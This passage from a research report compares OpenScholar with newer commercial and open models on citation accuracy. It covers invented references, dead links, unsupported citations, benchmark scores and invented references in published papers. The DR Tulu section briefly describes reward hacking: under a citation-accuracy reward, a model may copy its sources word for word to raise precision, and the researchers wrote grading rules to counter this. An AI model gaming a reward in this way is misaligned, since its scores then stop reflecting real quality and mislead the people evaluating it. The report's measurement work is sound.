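Citation F1 misses these problems because it measures only whether a cited passage supports a sentence. The passage can come from the original source, a later summary or an obscure study that mentions the result in passing. In the Casimir answer, OpenScholar-GPT-4o described "experiments by Chan et al." but cited a paper by Klimchitskaya and colleagues. If that paper describes Chan's experiments accurately, the citation counts as correct, although a researcher would normally cite Chan. An answer could also get a perfect F1 while leaving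 out every important paper on its topic.

### Why the search misses representative papers

Asai and colleagues acknowledge that OpenScholar doesn't consistently find the most representative or relevant papers. One likely reason is that it ranks passages largely by how well they match the question. A later paper's introduction may summarize a technique in nearly the same words as the question, while the paper that introduced the technique goes straight into the details. The later paper would rank higher unless the original had enough citations to outrank it.

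The age of the datastore explains some but not all of the outdated citations. The experts' newest sources on language models for search date from 2024, after the January 2023 cutoff of the datastore used in the tests, so OpenScholar could have found them only through its two online searches. But all three of the expert's Casimir papers appeared before the cutoff, so the problem there must have been the ranking, access to the papers or how the model chose among its passages. Asai and colleagues suggest that using publication dates and the network of citations between papers could improve the search.

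Access is a more basic limit, because OpenScholar can get only the abstract of a paywalled paper. The experts came from research institutions and probably had library subscriptions, though the preprint doesn't mention what they could access.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a subscription can make with other AI tools. The researchers had the tools search for 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They ran two coding agents, programs that can operate a web browser on the user's computer, both with and without a login to the University of Manchester's library.

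| Agent | Found without login | Found with login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Most of the additional articles were in Wiley journals, where Codex went from 21 to 53 of the 62 articles. These numbers can't be applied directly to OpenScholar, because the agents search differently and many of the articles mention the plume only in the body of the text, which makes access unusually important. But OpenScholar faces the same access barrier and has no way to log in.

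The missing papers can include important ones. Al Kalbani and colleagues count four of the 102 articles as essential because they are specifically about the plume. In a separate comparison, five tools all omitted one of the four, a 1998 article in the journal *Weather*. Wiley provides the text of the journal's articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them.

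Even with better access, a system would still have to recognize which papers matter. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents. All three identified the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance. But of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, Claude Code also classified 40% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%.

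The limit to open-access papers probably hurts OpenScholar more in some fields than in others. Asai and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to subjects where access to papers is more restricted. Their comparison with experts covers only computer science, physics and biomedicine, and ScholarQABench has no questions from the social sciences.

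## Whether the result holds for newer commercial models

OpenScholar-8B's lead over GPT-4o doesn't hold against newer commercial models that can search. On Ai2's updated version of the computer science test, a simple search agent running GPT-5 scored about 22 points higher than OpenScholar-8B. Search also makes invented references much rarer, but commercial systems that search still often cite real sources that don't fully support their claims.

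### Turner's objection and Ai2's case

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, wrote in May 2026 that OpenScholar had not been tested against GPT-5.5 with extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 or research tools such as Gemini Deep Research. He considers it an open question whether a specialized retrieval system would still outperform them. In his experience, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did, but he gives no counts.

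His objection is stronger for correctness than for citations. OpenScholar-8B beat GPT-4o by only 6.1 points on correctness, and a better model could easily overturn that lead. Its lead in citation F1 was about 48 points, mostly because GPT-4o couldn't look anything up. A newer model without search would have the same problem.

When Ai2 announced the *Nature* article in February 2026, it argued that general-purpose AI systems still struggle to ground their answers reliably in sources and often cite irrelevant work or invent references. The article's comparison with GPT-4o can't establish that this is true of current systems. Ai2 also emphasized that anyone can download and inspect the model, search index and data for free. This is an advantage even if OpenScholar doesn't have the highest score, because a research group can run the system on its own computers and find out which passages it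 retrieved and why, which isn't possible with a commercial service.

### Newer models answering from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* tested ten models by having them suggest references without searching. The topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models produced 69,557 references, and software looked for each one in three databases of papers.

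GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini, an earlier small model from OpenAI. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller still, invented 23.3%. Among Anthropic's small models, the rate rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

GPT-5-mini also listed less than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, 3,555 against 7,824. GPT-4o-mini gave more real papers, 4,282 against 3,149, but a user would have had to separate them from 3,542 references that the software couldn't confirm.

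These rates could be too high or too low. The matching rule rejected some real papers, and a check of 75 near misses found that 71 existed. But the totals also include some prompts that must have been much easier than others. Across the ten models, 74.1% of references were fake for prompts requesting "recent and influential" work and 55.0% for those requesting "seminal and foundational" work, compared with 41.7% for all prompts combined. If someone simply asks GPT-5-mini for recent papers, probably more than 11.4% of them will be fake.

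*GhostCite* tested larger models and found that 21.8% of the references from Claude 4 were invalid, as were 50.9% from GPT-5 and 59.5% from Gemini. GPT-5's rate is more than four times GPT-5-mini's in the other test, but this probably has more to do with the tests than with the models. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* points out that studies differ in how they ask for references, which details they check and what they count as a hallucination.

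Neither test used the ScholarQABench questions, so they don't show how much newer models would improve on GPT-4o's rates of 78.7% and 94.8%. But both found that the problem persisted in models newer than GPT-4o. The medical test by Topaz and colleagues, described earlier, also found it in models released in 2026.

### Invented links from models that search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports results for commercial systems with search turned on. The researchers tested the links in answers to 100 questions on subjects such as finance, science and technology. If a link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, they counted the link as invented.

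| System | Links tested | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The OpenScholar paper did not test GPT-4o with an ordinary web search, and the first row is the closest available substitute. About 9% of the links GPT-4o gave with search were invented, while most of the titles it listed from memory in the OpenScholar test were invented. The two tests used different questions, and one counted links while the other counted titles, but such a large gap suggests that search alone would have removed most of GPT-4o's fabricated citations.

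The last two systems in the table are deep research agents, which search many times before writing a long report. Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 links per question and had the highest rate of invented links. The researchers suspect that it combines parts of addresses from pages it has read. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question and invented far fewer, possibly because it cites only pages it has opened. The companies don't publish enough about their systems to confirm either explanation, but both are consistent with OpenScholar's fabrication rate of zero.

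A link test can overstate the problem because it counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, and because a model can give a bad link for a paper that exists. It can also understate the problem, since a working link may lead to a page unrelated to the claim.

The same researchers tested newer models on 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, again with search enabled. Dead links made up 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On healthcare and medicine questions, the rates were 7.1%, 17.4% and 5.3%. These figures include links to pages that once existed, so the share of invented links is probably lower.

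Dead links are fairly easy to fix. On 435 of the expert questions, the researchers gave the models a small program that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. The fix also needs a capable model, because GPT-5-nano ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed. The program never reads the page, so it can't detect when a cited page doesn't support the claim.

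### Real papers that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had models answer unsolved biomedical questions using ten research tools, including a search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers. It then checked whether each cited paper or clinical trial existed and whether its title and abstract supported the claim. Only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claims they were cited for.

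In one answer, a model wrote that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed ID it gave belongs to an eye study that doesn't mention vaccines.

| Model | Citations that exist | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
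| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

The last three columns are shares of the real citations. GLM-5.1 had only 97 of those, so its percentages are less certain. Most of its invented citations were clinical trial registration numbers, sometimes with a note that they came from its training.

GLM-5.1 also judged the citations, but it doesn't seem to have favored its own, since it scored them worst. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the citations instead, it found that 10.6% gave no support. When 149 citations were checked against the full text, 16.1% gave no support, so relying on abstracts probably didn't inflate the main figure much. In a small check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did, and experts haven't yet reviewed the citations.

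The failure rate depends more on whether partial support counts than on the choice of judge. Overall, 37.4% of real citations fully supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it, so the failure rate is about 16% if partial support counts and 63% if it doesn't. OpenScholar's citation recall requires full support for each sentence, which is one reason its scores look much worse than Jeong's 15.9% failure rate.

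The audit covers only models with downloadable weights. Jeong also ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, but scored their answers without auditing their citations, so the study doesn't measure how often they cite the wrong paper. The audit does show that a system with search can have almost no fabricated citations but many unsupported ones.

### OpenScholar on the updated benchmark

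Ai2 had compared OpenScholar with some newer commercial systems seven months before Turner's objection. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested OpenScholar-8B, under the name OpenSciLM, on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of 100 questions that people had typed into OpenScholar's public demo.

The score is the average of citation precision, citation recall, the share of paragraphs relevant to the question, and how well the answer covers a list of important points. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades all four. The team drew up the list from the answers of ten AI systems, whereas the original test relied on two experts' preferences.

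| System | Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 53.3 | $0.10 |
| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.3 | $0.39 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Perplexity's own | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini research models | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| Asta Scholar QA | GPT-4o-mini | 78.5 | $0.01 |
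| Asta Scholar QA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Asta Scholar QA | GPT-5 | 85.9 | $1.10 |

ReAct is a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this case Ai2's paper search. With GPT-4o, it scored slightly lower than OpenScholar-8B. Switching to GPT-5 raised its score by 26.5 points, putting it far above OpenScholar-8B. Turner was therefore right that the choice of GPT-4o matters. A newer model doesn't always help, though, since GPT-5-mini scored only 26.7 in the same agent.

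Asta Scholar QA, Ai2's successor to OpenScholar, uses much the same kind of pipeline, and its results support the case for specialized retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, it did about as well as the ReAct agent with GPT-5, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Switching Asta Scholar QA to GPT-5 added 7.4 points but made each answer about 90 times as expensive.

OpenScholar-8B is still by far the cheapest system in the table. One OpenAI Deep Research answer costs as much as about 450 OpenScholar-8B answers. But low cost is now a weaker argument for OpenScholar, because Asta Scholar QA with GPT-4o-mini scored 20 points higher at about a cent per question. Someone with thousands of questions to run might still accept OpenScholar-8B's lower score to save money.

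The 58.0 measures more than citation accuracy, and OpenScholar-8B could have lost many of its points on coverage, where a small model is at a disadvantage. The citation rules also favor systems that quote their sources. The judge can give a citation without a quotation only half credit, based on the paper's title, so a system with accurate citations could still score lower.

The judge also doesn't check whether the cited papers exist, so Bragg and colleagues discarded quotations from systems that had no access to the literature and would probably have made them up. ScholarQA-CS2 therefore tests whether citations support claims and can't measure how often systems fabricate them.

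The team also asked experts to rank answers from six systems. The experts' ranking agreed only moderately with the automatic judge's (correlation 0.47). Excluding Elicit, a commercial research tool that the experts ranked lower than the automatic judge did, raised the correlation to 0.80. The gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5 and OpenScholar-8B is probably real, but the order of systems a few points apart is much less certain.

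### Citation scores for DR Tulu and commercial systems

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports separate citation scores on the same 100 questions. DR Tulu-8B is an open deep research model from a team that includes several of OpenScholar's developers. OpenScholar follows a fixed series of steps, whereas DR Tulu chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary. DR Tulu marks each claim with the identifier of the source text.

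| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citations per answer | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3 | 37.6 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5 | 29.4 | 8.6 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8 | 45.6 | 28.1 | $0.29 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 | 79.6 | $1.80 |
| Asta Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 | 61.2 | $1.30 |
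| DR Tulu-8B | 90.5 | 71.6 | 35.8 | $0.002 |

All four commercial search products scored below 50 on citation recall. Their precision was better, but ScholarQA-CS2 scores precision more leniently than the original benchmark, because a citation passes if it supports even part of the claim. These numbers aren't directly comparable with OpenScholar-8B's citation F1 of 47.9 on the older questions.

OpenAI Deep Research's row may contain an error. Its four scores average 76.9, but the paper gives its overall score as 79.6. If the overall score is right, the four scores together are about 11 points too low.

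The commercial products were also at a disadvantage. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 provide links without the supporting text, while DR Tulu always supplies the text it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore downloaded each linked page and gave it to the judge. When a paywall or technical block prevents this, the judge may receive little more than a title and can award only half credit. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in the text the judge received, and the commercial products' rates of unsupported citations are probably lower than these scores suggest.

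DR Tulu may also have had an advantage because it was trained on questions similar to those in the test. Some of its training questions came from OpenScholar's users, as did the test questions, whereas the commercial products had to handle questions of every kind.

Even so, a better search tool doesn't explain DR Tulu's scores. With DR Tulu's tools, GPT-5 had a precision of 42.5 and a recall of 33.7, lower than with its own search. Qwen3-8B, the model the team started from, scored 53.7 and 40.3 with those tools. Training on example searches and answers written by GPT-5 raised these scores to 65.3 and 51.6. The rest of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for better ones.

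Training helped DR Tulu much more than OpenScholar-8B, which gained only 5.6 points of citation F1. One likely reason is that DR Tulu practiced searching and citing and got feedback, while OpenScholar-8B learned from finished examples. The reward for citations seems to have mattered at times. The team turned it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped helping, then turned it back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps because citation quality had dropped.

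Rewarding citation accuracy can also encourage a model to copy its sources word for word, since copying can produce high precision. Shao and colleagues watched for this by having another model compare answers during training and write new grading rules against such tricks.

Asta Scholar QA, which uses the commercial model Claude Sonnet, had the best citation scores in the table. This suggests that a commercial model can cite accurately when the surrounding system gives it relevant passages and tracks which passage supports each claim, and that the low scores of commercial products don't reflect a fixed limit of their models.

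The newest commercial systems with citation results in this report, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The tests don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which may well do better.

### Invented references in published papers

Laboratory tests measure what models produce before anyone checks it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for invented references that researchers had left in their papers. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, and estimated that the four collections they studied would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

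The team first searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove non-academic items and clean up badly extracted titles, then searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real references still had no match, for example because of formatting problems. The share without a match had been stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the team treated that earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as invented.

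| Collection | Type | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law and humanities preprints | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published journal papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The figure for the year is partly a projection, because the data stop in August and the team assumed the trends would continue. The PubMed Central number also appears to be scaled up from a 10% sample. But the method allows for spelling differences and checks only titles, so it misses some kinds of error, and the four collections hold only part of the scientific literature.

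The invented references are spread across many papers, mostly with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This is more consistent with authors accepting a few of a model's suggestions without checking them than with papers written entirely by a model.

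Peer review doesn't catch most invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists.

These counts don't show whether newer models cite better than GPT-4o. The audit doesn't identify which references a model invented or which model was behind any reference. Papers posted in August 2025 may contain text from models that were already a year or two old. The percentages are also much lower than in laboratory tests because authors found most of the references themselves and removed some of the bad ones.

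The audit doesn't show whether the models could search, either. The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, well after researchers started using ChatGPT to help them write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the spread of AI search tools and research assistants that add citations automatically. If so, some of the invented references came from systems that could search, as the invented links in commercial answers did. But the data also fit another explanation, that more people were asking memory-only models for references.
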